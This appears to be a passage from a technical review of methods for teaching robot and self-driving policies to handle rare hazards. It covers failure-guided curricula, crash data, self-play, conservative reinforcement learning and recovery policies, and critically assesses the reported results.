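PSC can only choose among kinds of terrain and events that the designers have already put in the simulator. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, have a language model write new terrain for a robot that climbs over rubble and jumps gaps. Their method, Failure-Guided Curriculum Tree Search (FCTS), repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of validation terrains, and find the place where it most often stops.
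2. Give the language model the location, the cause of the failure, the robot's posture, a height map and images of the surroundings.
3. Have the model write one terrain that reproduces the failure, one that varies it and one that combines the two.
4. Train the policy on these terrains and on older ones in equal shares.

Training on a new terrain can make a policy worse, so FCTS keeps the earlier policies and can return to them. It arranges them in a tree and chooses which one to train further by the score

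$$Q+c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N_{\text{child}}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the best result found so far along a branch, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited a policy, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. To estimate a new policy's potential, FCTS trains three temporary copies of it for two more rounds each. The search expands the tree about 25 times in 24 hours.

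Parameswaran and colleagues tested the policies in a simulated copy of a real debris site. They compared FCTS with Extreme Parkour, a hand-designed curriculum, and with two versions of Eurekaverse, in which a language model also writes terrain but is given only the policies' overall performance. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the end of the route.

| Route | Extreme Parkour | Better version of Eurekaverse | FCTS |
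|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.8 | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Hard | 11.8 | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Very hard | 0.6 | 0.8 | 11.4 |

These gains are far larger than those PSC achieved in simulation, perhaps because the older curricula contained little that resembled rubble. Results were mixed at a second site, which had exposed beams and wide gaps. FCTS completed 10.2 per cent of runs on one route, compared with 25.0 per cent for Eurekaverse, and 27.7 per cent on another, compared with 23.8 per cent for the modified version.

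The comparison probably overstates the value of the failure reports. FCTS produces a collection of policies, none of them trained on the site's terrain, but Parameswaran and colleagues picked the one that did best there. FCTS also differs from Eurekaverse in that it uses tree search and repeats old terrain. An experiment that kept both but withheld the failure reports would show how much the reports contribute.

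### Difficulty learned for each route

How hard an obstacle is for a robot also depends on how the robot approaches it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, therefore rate the difficulty of routes instead of terrain. Their method, TACL, runs the current policy on random routes and trains a network to predict the probability $d_i$ that the policy will fail on each segment $i$. The network's inputs are the shape of the ground, the previous segment and the angle of the turn between the two segments.

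TACL then looks for routes of moderate difficulty. It starts with a route, shifts the waypoints at random and calculates how far the new route is from a target difficulty $d^{*}$:

$$E=\sum_i |d_i-d^{*}|+\text{penalties for impossible routes}.$$

The search always accepts a change that lowers $E$, and accepts one that raises $E$ with probability $e^{-(E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}})/T}$. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the search less likely to accept worse routes. As the policy improves, the same target leads to taller platforms and wider gaps.

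Liu and colleagues compared TACL with Extreme Parkour's hand-designed curriculum on the hardest version of each of four obstacle types. The table shows the percentage of routes completed.

| Obstacle | Hand-designed, after 5,000 rounds | Hand-designed, after 50,000 rounds | TACL, after 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94 | 82 | 98 |
| Gaps | 78 | 30 | 96 |
| Parkour | 81 | 62 | 47 |
| Hurdles | 93 | 89 | 96 |
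| Average | 86.5 | 65.8 | 84.3 |

After 50,000 rounds, TACL led by 18.5 points on average. But the hand-designed curriculum had been slightly better after only 5,000 rounds and then got worse, probably because the policy adapted too closely to the curriculum's fixed routes. A developer who stopped early would have had an equally good policy for these tests. TACL was weakest on the parkour obstacles, which require a particular manoeuvre that its search rarely found.

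The policy's performance depended heavily on how accurately TACL predicted difficulty. TACL's network first compresses the description of each segment. On a separate map, removing this step cut the accuracy of its success-or-failure predictions from 92.5 to 67.3 per cent, and the share of routes the resulting policy completed fell from 94.6 to 47.4 per cent. A policy trained on random routes completed 35.2 per cent.

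The clearest evidence about the effect of sparse training data comes from a test in which robots climbed platforms from many directions. Policies trained with the hand-designed curriculum, which included steps just as high but only on predefined routes, succeeded in 58.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 98.4 per cent for policies trained with TACL. The robot and the range of heights were the same, so the robot was physically able to climb the platforms when its policy had practised approaching them from different angles.

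## Driving trials that add data near hazards

Driving policies mostly learn from recordings of people who seldom come close to a crash, whereas legged robots can fall thousands of times in simulation while they practise a difficult approach. Developers of driving policies therefore have to create or collect near-hazard examples. They can alter the recordings, add footage of accidents or let simulated cars crash into each other. Such data may not resemble the hazards that a car will meet on the road, and training on them may make the policy worse at ordinary driving.

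### Pushing the car off its path

Around 1990, Pomerleau trained ALVINN on shifted camera images, an early way to teach a policy to recover. DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, adds random noise to the expert's commands during recording. The method matches the noise to the errors that the trained policy is likely to make, so the recorded corrections start from roughly the places that the policy will later reach. Unlike DAgger, DART does not require the learner itself to make the mistakes.

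In 2018, Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo described ChauffeurNet, a driving network whose training relied on altered recordings of human driving. Training the network only to copy human drivers had not been enough, even with about 30 million examples. The researchers took stretches of recorded driving, moved the car off its path partway through, and fitted a smooth route back. Some altered routes hit other vehicles or left the road, and extra loss terms penalized the network for predicting such outcomes.

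These methods mainly train the policy to recover when its own car drifts. Other road users still move as they did in the recording, so the policy gets no extra practice with drivers who cut in or pedestrians who step out.

### Crash footage for a world model

The world models Vista and GEM, which predict driving video, are biased towards safe endings. To correct this bias, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trains a world model on videos of real accidents, which show other road users behaving dangerously.

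The new model, called a neutral world model in the study, starts from a general video generator. It is trained on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash and the rest show the uneventful driving before one. Because most driving is straight, the training repeats clips of turns five times. After this repetition, MM-AU supplies 51 per cent of the training samples, and crash clips make up 41 per cent of all samples.

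The study also changes the loss. An ordinary video loss counts every part of the picture equally, so scenery dominates it, while the car that is about to cause a crash may fill only a small area. The new loss gives each location in the compressed video the weight

$$W=1+q\,\bar A,$$

where $\bar A$ is larger in areas occupied by road users, and $q$ is 1 if their positions are available for that frame and 0 otherwise. The background keeps its normal weight, so the model still has to learn what an ordinary street looks like.

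The main test used 100 accident scenes that the model had not trained on. Predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the collision. Each model received one image and the camera car's upcoming path, and had to predict how everyone else would move. People then judged whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it. The same procedure on clips without a crash gave the false alarm rate.

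| Share of predicted futures with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crash, 0.5 seconds ahead | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Uneventful clips from MM-AU | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Routine clips from nuScenes | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

Vista and GEM missed fewer crashes when they started closer to the impact, but they still missed most crashes at all four starting times. In the videos without a collision, the camera car most often left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down. In others, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one Vista video, a crossing van vanished.

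Half a second before impact is usually too late to prevent a crash. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in that time, less than its braking distance. The 86 per cent figure therefore shows that the model can recognize a crash in progress, but not that it could warn a driver early enough.

The false alarms matter because crashes are far rarer on the road than in the training data. Suppose one clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, and the model predicts a collision in 86 per cent of crash clips and 1 per cent of the rest. Only about one predicted collision in 120 would be real, so a car that braked hard at every prediction would itself be dangerous.

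The study instead used the model to compare possible actions in 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, where two driving policies had proposed different paths and only one was good. The world model generated a four-second future for each path, and a fixed formula scored the futures for safety, progress and comfort. On NAVSIM's scale from 0 to 1, the chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral world model, while always choosing the good path would have averaged 0.959. Since every bad path scored below 0.2, Vista probably picked the good path in about 58 to 66 per cent of scenes and the neutral world model in about 77 to 82 per cent.

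In a final trial, researchers in Wisconsin drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that they pulled across its path on a cart. They made six runs, some with snow on the ground or a parked vehicle hiding the dummy. From each run they took five moments before the dummy began to cross and five while it was crossing, and at each moment the models chose whether to drive on or brake.

| Share of correct choices | Vista | Neutral world model |
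|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crosses (drive on) | 100% | 90% |
| While the dummy crosses (brake) | 30% | 100% |

All three mistakes of the neutral world model were at the last moment before a crossing, when it chose to brake slightly too early. Vista's mistakes would have sent the van towards the dummy. The 30 moments in each row come from only six runs, so they are less informative than 30 separate encounters. The van also moved slowly, at about 2 to 4 metres per second, and a person drove it throughout. The model takes 23 seconds to generate one video, so it cannot yet steer a car in traffic.

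The added data show actual crashes, so they match real hazards unusually well. The skill also carried over to a van and a dummy absent from the training data. Ordinary driving got only slightly worse, with a few more false alarms and some early braking. The comparison with Vista and GEM does not isolate the effect of the crash footage, because those models also differ from the new one in their other training data, loss and design. The study tested the model without the extra weight on road users, but measured only how well it followed prescribed movements. Training the same model on routine clips alone would show how much the crash footage contributed.

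Real accident videos are scarce and usually come from a single camera. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) therefore adds artificial ones. It disturbs the behaviour of cars in the CARLA simulator to cause collisions, and uses video generators to insert new hazards into scenes based on 10,000 ordinary driving clips. People then check the generated videos and discard implausible ones.

### Collision courses built from ordinary recordings

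A world model can only help a car choose among paths that a driving policy has already proposed. Other methods, called post-training, retrain the policy itself after it has learned to imitate people. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turn uneventful recordings into near-crashes with a known way out. Their method works as follows:

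1. Build a three-dimensional copy of a recorded scene in which each vehicle can move separately.
2. Pick a point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the recorded route, and plan a path that brings another vehicle there at the same time as the camera car.
3. Plan an escape for the camera car, by steering around the other vehicle or by braking.
4. Render what the cameras would have recorded during the escape, and discard scenes with visible faults.

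The method produced 188 usable near-crashes from 53 recorded scenes. Theocharous and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 ordinary scenes for training, so critical moments made up almost half of the data. They retrained two policies, SparseDrive and UniAD, but left the parts that interpret camera images unchanged.

SparseDrive plans by choosing a path from a list of typical ones and adjusting it. Its original 18 paths came from ordinary driving, so Theocharous and colleagues added nine taken from the escapes. They then tested both policies in 2,000 runs each on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop simulator that puts other vehicles on a collision course. To test ordinary driving, they compared planned paths with human driving recorded in nuScenes.

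| Measure | SparseDrive before | SparseDrive after | UniAD before | UniAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP runs with a crash | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| – oncoming vehicle | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| – stationary vehicle | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| – vehicle from the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary driving: distance from the human path after 3 seconds | 0.95 m | 1.62 m | 1.77 m | 1.73 m |
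| Ordinary driving: planned collisions within 3 seconds | 0.23% | 0.34% | 1.01% | 0.96% |

SparseDrive's crashes fell by almost half after retraining. Adding the nine paths without retraining raised the crash rate to 57.0 per cent, so the longer list of paths did not cause the improvement. The test situations were the same before and after, so the drop is good evidence that a lack of suitable examples had caused many of the crashes. Most of the remaining crashes involved oncoming vehicles, which leave less time to react than stationary ones. A small margin would explain that pattern, although more varied examples might still help.

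The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than reported. SparseDrive did best in closed-loop tests after two rounds of retraining and then got worse, and Theocharous and colleagues reported the version from round two. Choosing a version by its test results favours versions that scored well by chance. They also did not compare it with a policy given the same retraining on ordinary scenes only.

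In ordinary driving, the distance between SparseDrive's path and the human driver's after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. This isn't necessarily dangerous because, as Yang and colleagues point out, two paths can be equally far from the human one while one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking. But collisions in SparseDrive's planned paths also rose slightly in ordinary scenes. The policy may have learned to swerve or brake when nothing is wrong, because near-crashes made up half its training. If so, some of the safety gain came from general caution, which a closed-loop test in ordinary traffic could reveal.

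Adding examples near a hazard evidently does not help every policy that lacks them. After UniAD was trained on such examples, the distance at three seconds between its planned path and the prescribed escape fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres on 20 new near-crashes. But its crash rate in NeuroNCAP fell by only 1.5 points, about what chance alone could produce. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that the escapes were harder for UniAD to use because it has no list of ready-made paths, but they did not test this.

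The generated hazards cover only some of the dangers on a road. All of them involve vehicles, and the moving ones travel at 15 to 30 kilometres an hour. None includes a pedestrian stepping out or a vehicle braking suddenly in front of the car. NeuroNCAP also tests crossing, oncoming and stationary vehicles, so SparseDrive faced much the same kinds of danger in the test as in training.

### Paths that the car should not take

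Near-crashes add new situations to the training data, while another method adds examples of bad actions in ordinary situations. An expert recording shows one good path through a scene, but not which nearby paths would end in a collision or off the road.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, find such paths automatically. For each recorded scene, they search 16,000 possible paths for ones that stay within an average of 1 metre of the expert's path but get a safety score of zero. During training they use those at least 0.3 metres away. About 86 per cent of the training scenes have at least one.

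Let $a$ be the average distance between a bad path and the expert's path, and $d$ the distance between the bad path and the one that the policy predicts. The policy then receives the penalty

$$\max(0,\;0.9\,a-d).$$

If a bad path is 0.8 metres from the expert's, the penalty applies whenever the policy's path comes within 0.72 metres of the bad path. A policy that follows the expert exactly incurs no penalty, so the penalty does not conflict with imitation. A second part of the training teaches the network to rank the expert's path above the bad ones for the same scene. Both parts are needed only during training.

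The resulting policy, NegWAM, builds on an earlier policy, DriveWAM. The table compares their scores on NAVSIM, where higher is better and the maximum is 100. The hard scenes have two stages, the recorded scene and a set of generated follow-up scenes, so each component has two scores.

| NAVSIM score | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes, overall | 37.7 | 40.4 |
| – avoiding collisions | 96.8 / 79.5 | 96.6 / 79.2 |
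| – staying on the road surface | 88.7 / 75.8 | 94.4 / 78.0 |
| Routine scenes, overall | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| – avoiding collisions | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| – staying on the road surface | 96.7 | 98.4 |

Zhang and colleagues included a control that many such trials lack, with the same extra training but no bad paths. Its score on hard scenes rose only from 37.7 to 38.2, so the bad paths account for most of the gain. Routine driving improved too.

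But the policy's gain came mainly from staying on the road, and it got no better at avoiding collisions. The choice of bad paths probably explains this, because in most ordinary scenes a path less than a metre from the expert's is more likely to cross the edge of the road than to hit another vehicle. The safety score also counts all failures equally, so a path that clips the kerb gets the same label as one that hits a cyclist.

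On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that neither NegWAM nor DriveWAM had trained on, the added examples raised the overall driving score from 27.2 to 30.6. The gain came entirely from easy scenarios, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 on hard scenarios and from 12.6 to 10.8 on extreme ones. In one NAVSIM scene, NegWAM drove into a stopped vehicle, while DriveWAM slowed down behind it. The added examples covered where the road ends but contained few of the interactions that make a scenario extreme.

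### Traffic that creates its own hazards

In self-play, every road user in a simulation runs the same policy, and the policy learns from all of their experience at once. The road users create hazards for each other, so nobody has to collect or design them.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published example. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The policy learned without any human driving data. In under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, it drove 1.6 billion kilometres, almost four times as far as Waymo's taxis had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

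If all the copies drove equally well, they would soon stop endangering one another. Gigaflow therefore gives each one its own reward, with random weights on reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, among other things. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each copy is given its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to learn to handle reckless driving around it.

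In a smaller project with a similar design, careless drivers were involved in a disproportionate share of collisions. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) drew each vehicle's penalty for collisions at random between 0 and 1. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a penalty below 0.1, whereas only about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include one.

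Ordinary driving still dominates the data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as the policy improved, most steps no longer helped it learn, so they dropped up to 80 per cent of all steps and kept those where an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. This makes the remaining steps at most five times as common in training, so an event that occurs once in 100,000 steps remains rare. Increasing the total number of steps is more effective, since a trillion steps would contain ten million such events.

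Some skills did need that volume. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the outermost lane still failed some of the time after 10 billion steps, and they didn't all get through reliably until 100 billion. Another test, in which closed roads forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps.

The finished policy beat specialized policies on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios on one of these benchmarks, Waymax, which replays real scenes with simulated traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy could have avoided only five of these collisions and that it was at fault in those five. In most of the others, another vehicle swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

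Their best-known figure is an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. But they made the test conditions easier than those in training by reducing the random disturbances, letting the cars react more often and setting every driver to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how rarely careful copies of one policy crash into each other, and it can't be used to estimate crash rates on streets with careless drivers.

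### How well self-play matches real traffic

Copies of a policy can learn to rely on each other's habits. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and found almost no at-fault collisions when they drove among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed simple rules, the rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. The same pattern appeared with both a simple and a more complex reward, and the gap was larger with the complex one. According to the study, Gigaflow's random rewards close much of this gap because they expose a policy to many kinds of driver.

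People may still behave in ways that no simulated driver does. *SPACeR* (2025) calls the difference between self-play policies and human drivers one of the main obstacles to using these policies on real roads. Self-play is not always better even in simulation. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained among up to ten copies of itself did about as well on average as one trained among recorded and rule-based traffic. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the autonomous-truck developer Plus nevertheless describes using self-play to prepare its trucks for rare encounters.

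Gigaflow's policy also receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, with some noise, instead of finding them in camera images. So it could not have learned, for example, to recognize a closed lane from a row of cones or a flooded road from its reflections. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say developers would have to model sensors much more closely before putting such a policy in a real car. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that the training roads were also synthetic.

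Sisask and colleagues tried to follow the same approach for a car they want to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and much less simulated driving. On the standard test routes in CARLA, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored 93.

Many of the failures involved ordinary traffic rules rather than emergencies. The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. At junctions where one of two cars had to yield, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one of 63 scenarios. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who should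 go first, which would be dangerous around human drivers who expect others to follow the rules. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the car drove across in front of them in 15 per cent of cases.

The amount of experience does not explain the difference between the two policies. One trained on 630 years of simulated driving and collided in 4.32 per cent of Waymax scenarios, while the other, which used a different kind of network, trained on 57 years and collided in 2.20 per cent. Gigaflow's policy, with 9,500 years of experience and a larger network, collided in 0.43 per cent.

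Sisask and colleagues also examined 56 failures in Waymax individually. In 45 per cent, the car hit the edge of the road or left too little room when passing another vehicle. Training almost certainly included many examples of road edges, since simulated cars drive beside them all the time. The reward penalizes contact with an edge, but it doesn't reward extra clearance, apart from a small bonus for staying near the middle of the lane. Training with this reward does little to teach the car to leave a margin for error, so a small steering error or an unfamiliar bend can cause a collision.

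## Trials of conservative policies and fallback controllers

The self-play cars learned to avoid the edge of the road but not to keep well clear of it. Conservative methods enforce a wider margin instead of adding data. According to the earlier margin calculation, too much caution does far less harm than too little. In trials, however, the effects of caution have ranged from almost no harm to more than 40 per cent of runs left unfinished.

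### Why a learner prefers actions it knows little about

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try actions for itself. Suppose a car is closing in on a parked lorry. The recordings contain 10,000 examples of braking in this state and one example each of ten other manoeuvres. Braking is worth 10 points on average and each of the others 8, but single outcomes have a standard deviation of 3 points.

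The estimate for braking is accurate to about 0.03 points, while the other ten estimates are each typically off by 3 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten averages 12.6. In about 95 per cent of such datasets, at least one manoeuvre has a higher estimate than braking. A policy that picks the highest estimate then chooses the wrong manoeuvre and overrates it by almost 5 points, and more recordings of braking would not prevent this.

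A neural network can also assign a mistakenly high value to an action that never appears in the data, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The error then spreads because the Q-learning target for each state uses the highest value in the next state. An agent learning online would try the action and correct the estimate. In offline learning, the agent gets no new experience to correct its errors, so they accumulate, according to *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

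Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty $\Gamma$ that is large where the data are thin:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a).$$

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this pessimism with ordinary exploration, which raises uncertain estimates so that the agent collects the missing data. In the lorry example, subtracting two standard errors from every estimate cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 95 per cent to about 4 per cent. But if one of the ten manoeuvres were really worth 12 points, the pessimistic policy would choose it only about 9 per cent of the time.

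### How Conservative Q-Learning lowers the estimates

Measuring a network's uncertainty is difficult, so Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid doing it. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the usual training loss for each recorded state:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The logarithm is close to the highest action value in the state, so minimizing the loss lowers the values of whichever actions look best. The other term raises the values of actions in the data $\mathcal{D}$. For good actions that appear in the data, the two effects largely cancel.

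A simpler version of the method shows the size of the effect. Let $\pi$ be the learned policy and $\beta$ the recorded behaviour. If a table stores the values, one update sets each of them to

$$\text{usual target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the recorded drivers braked 90 per cent of the time and swerved 10 per cent, while the learned policy does the reverse. With $\alpha=1$, the update lowers the value of swerving by 8 points and raises that of braking by about 0.9. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. Their proofs cover values stored in tables and some kinds of network, but not deep networks in general.

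"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares the value each method predicted for its policy with the reward the policy actually earned on a simulated one-legged hopper. A common safeguard against overestimation is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, this method still overestimated its policy's value by 3.7 million points with two networks and by about 24,000 with twenty, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) underestimated its policy's value by 43. When the recordings mixed random and expert runs, CQL scored 110.5 and behaviour cloning scored 10.1, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On purely expert recordings, the two scored about the same. These scores measure reward, not how often either policy failed near a hazard.

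CQL compares actions only within recorded states, so it offers little protection if a car slides into a state missing from the recordings. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may reach such states once deployed.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, finds that CQL tends to be too cautious because it underestimates the value of actions too much. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by adding up rewards over several recorded steps before relying on an estimate. It outperformed one-step methods on the same family of benchmarks, and its policies avoided the usual drop in performance when they began to learn from new experience. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the explicit penalty with a Bayesian method and gives an existence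 proof that such an approach can have an advantage. *A Tutorial* (2025) still counts CQL among the best-performing offline algorithms.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

When a policy can still collect experience, designers can make it cautious by changing what it optimizes. One option is to limit upper-tail risk instead of average cost. If $C$ is the cost of a run, the average over the worst share $q$ of runs is

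$$\text{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-v)\big]\Big\}.$$

This form is convenient for training because it contains only an ordinary average and one extra number, $v$, to adjust.

In the coin-toss example from the boundary theorem, an average cost limit of 25 lets the agent use the bolder of two policies in 37.5 per cent of runs and earn 75 points. If the worst tenth of runs must average no more than 25, the agent can use the bold policy in only 3.75 per cent of runs, and its reward falls to 61.5. Lowering the average cost limit for all runs from 25 to 11.5 would have the same effect. In more complex tasks, a lower overall limit differs from a limit on the worst tenth because it also discourages small, frequent costs that never put a run in the worst tenth.

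Neither change reveals a danger that is missing from the data. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a fall, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and no other run is penalized. The average penalty is 0.1 points, and the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is 2 points, so the tail measure gives the fall 20 times the weight. But a sample of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no fall, in which case both estimates are zero.

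Constraints can also slow a robot down everywhere. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged Go1 robot to run to a goal past obstacles. In simulation, the plain policy collided in 21.7 per cent of runs. A policy trained with a multiplier method to limit collisions collided in 9.1 per cent, but it averaged 1.41 metres per second in successful runs, compared with 2.39 for the plain policy. Also halving the reward for speed lowered the collision rate only to 7.4 per cent and raised the share of runs that ran out of time from 13.5 to 43.5 per cent.

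### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

A robot need not be cautious everywhere if it can tell when caution is necessary. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between a task policy, which considers only reward, and a recovery policy, which considers only safety. A safety critic decides which of them acts. It predicts

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big],$$

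where $c$ is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the run, so this is the probability of a future violation, with later ones counting for less. The method works as follows:

1. Collect recordings that deliberately include violations, and train the critic and the recovery policy on them.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
3. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
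4. Record the result as if the proposed action had caused it, so that the task policy learns that risky proposals lead to a retreat.
5. Continue to train all three networks on the new experience.

Without the relabelling in step 4, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. In six simulated tasks, including lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical research robot that had to steer around obstacles, it was 3 times as high, though each method had only three training runs. The other methods included multiplier methods and a risk-sensitive objective. Those that used a critic trained it on the same recordings, so Recovery RL's advantage came from how it used the critic, not from better data. Most of the other methods completed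 about as many tasks but committed far more violations, so caution reduced performance almost not at all in these tests.

The method's drawback was its reliance on data collected near hazards. To collect this data for the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the agent toward the nearest obstacle. Without initial training on such data, the method did much worse at block lifting, although 1,000 recorded steps worked well for that task instead of the usual 20,000.

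In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The warning may have come too late to leave enough room to recover, or the recovery policy may have been too weak. On the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements did much better than one that reacted without planning.

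### Running fast with a cautious backup

He et al. applied the same division to their running robot. Their critic, a reach-avoid network, uses the robot's speed, its goal and the distance to obstacles in 11 directions to predict whether the fast policy will reach the goal without a collision. If the critic predicts failure, the system searches for a velocity that the critic rates as safe and that brings the robot closer to the goal. The recovery policy then follows that velocity until the fast policy can safely resume.

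The table gives results from simulated courses with obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training. Timeouts in the last row are the runs that neither succeeded nor collided.

| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Fast policy, half the reward for speed | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
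| Fast policy with recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Half the reward for speed, with recovery policy | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| Multiplier method with recovery policy | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

Adding the recovery policy to the fast policy cut collisions by 16 percentage points but raised success by less than 2. Most of the collisions it prevented became timeouts, often because the robot got stuck among dense obstacles. For a robot near people, a timeout is much better than a crash, but the task is still unfinished. The second and third rows have nearly the same average speed, but there were far fewer collisions with the recovery policy. Slowing down where the critic predicts danger evidently prevents more collisions than slowing down in general.

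The critic learned from 200,000 simulated episodes of the fast policy, so it had many more examples of collisions than a real robot could safely collect. For each collision, He and colleagues raised the danger label gradually over the last ten steps before it, much as intrinsic fear marks the states before a catastrophe. Without this gradual increase, the robot collided in 14.7 per cent of runs instead of 5.7.

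On a real robot, the complete system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites. Its one collision in a dim corridor happened because the network that estimates distances from camera images missed an object, and the critic cannot respond to obstacles missing from its inputs. The critic also learned only from stationary obstacles, so He and colleagues warn that a fast-moving object could still hit the robot.

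### Stopping a car is not enough

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) adds a fallback to learned driving policies without retraining them. Before the car follows a planned path, fixed rules score the path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre from a small library that includes braking, creeping forward, steering around an obstacle and reversing. If the new path fails the same checks, the model revises it.

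The next table shows what each part contributed when the system supervised the policy SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, the benchmark of matched routes.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule check and a conservative fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of surroundings as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
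| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Complete system with exact simulator data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting dangerous paths prevented most collisions but lowered the success rate, since the car often had no good alternative. The recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by 9.4 points but almost tripled collisions from their lowest level, because driving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Other cautious add-ons lowered the success rate more. On a subset of the routes, braking whenever the car broke a safe-distance rule reduced it from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent, and slowing down whenever the policy was uncertain reduced it to 46.3 per cent.

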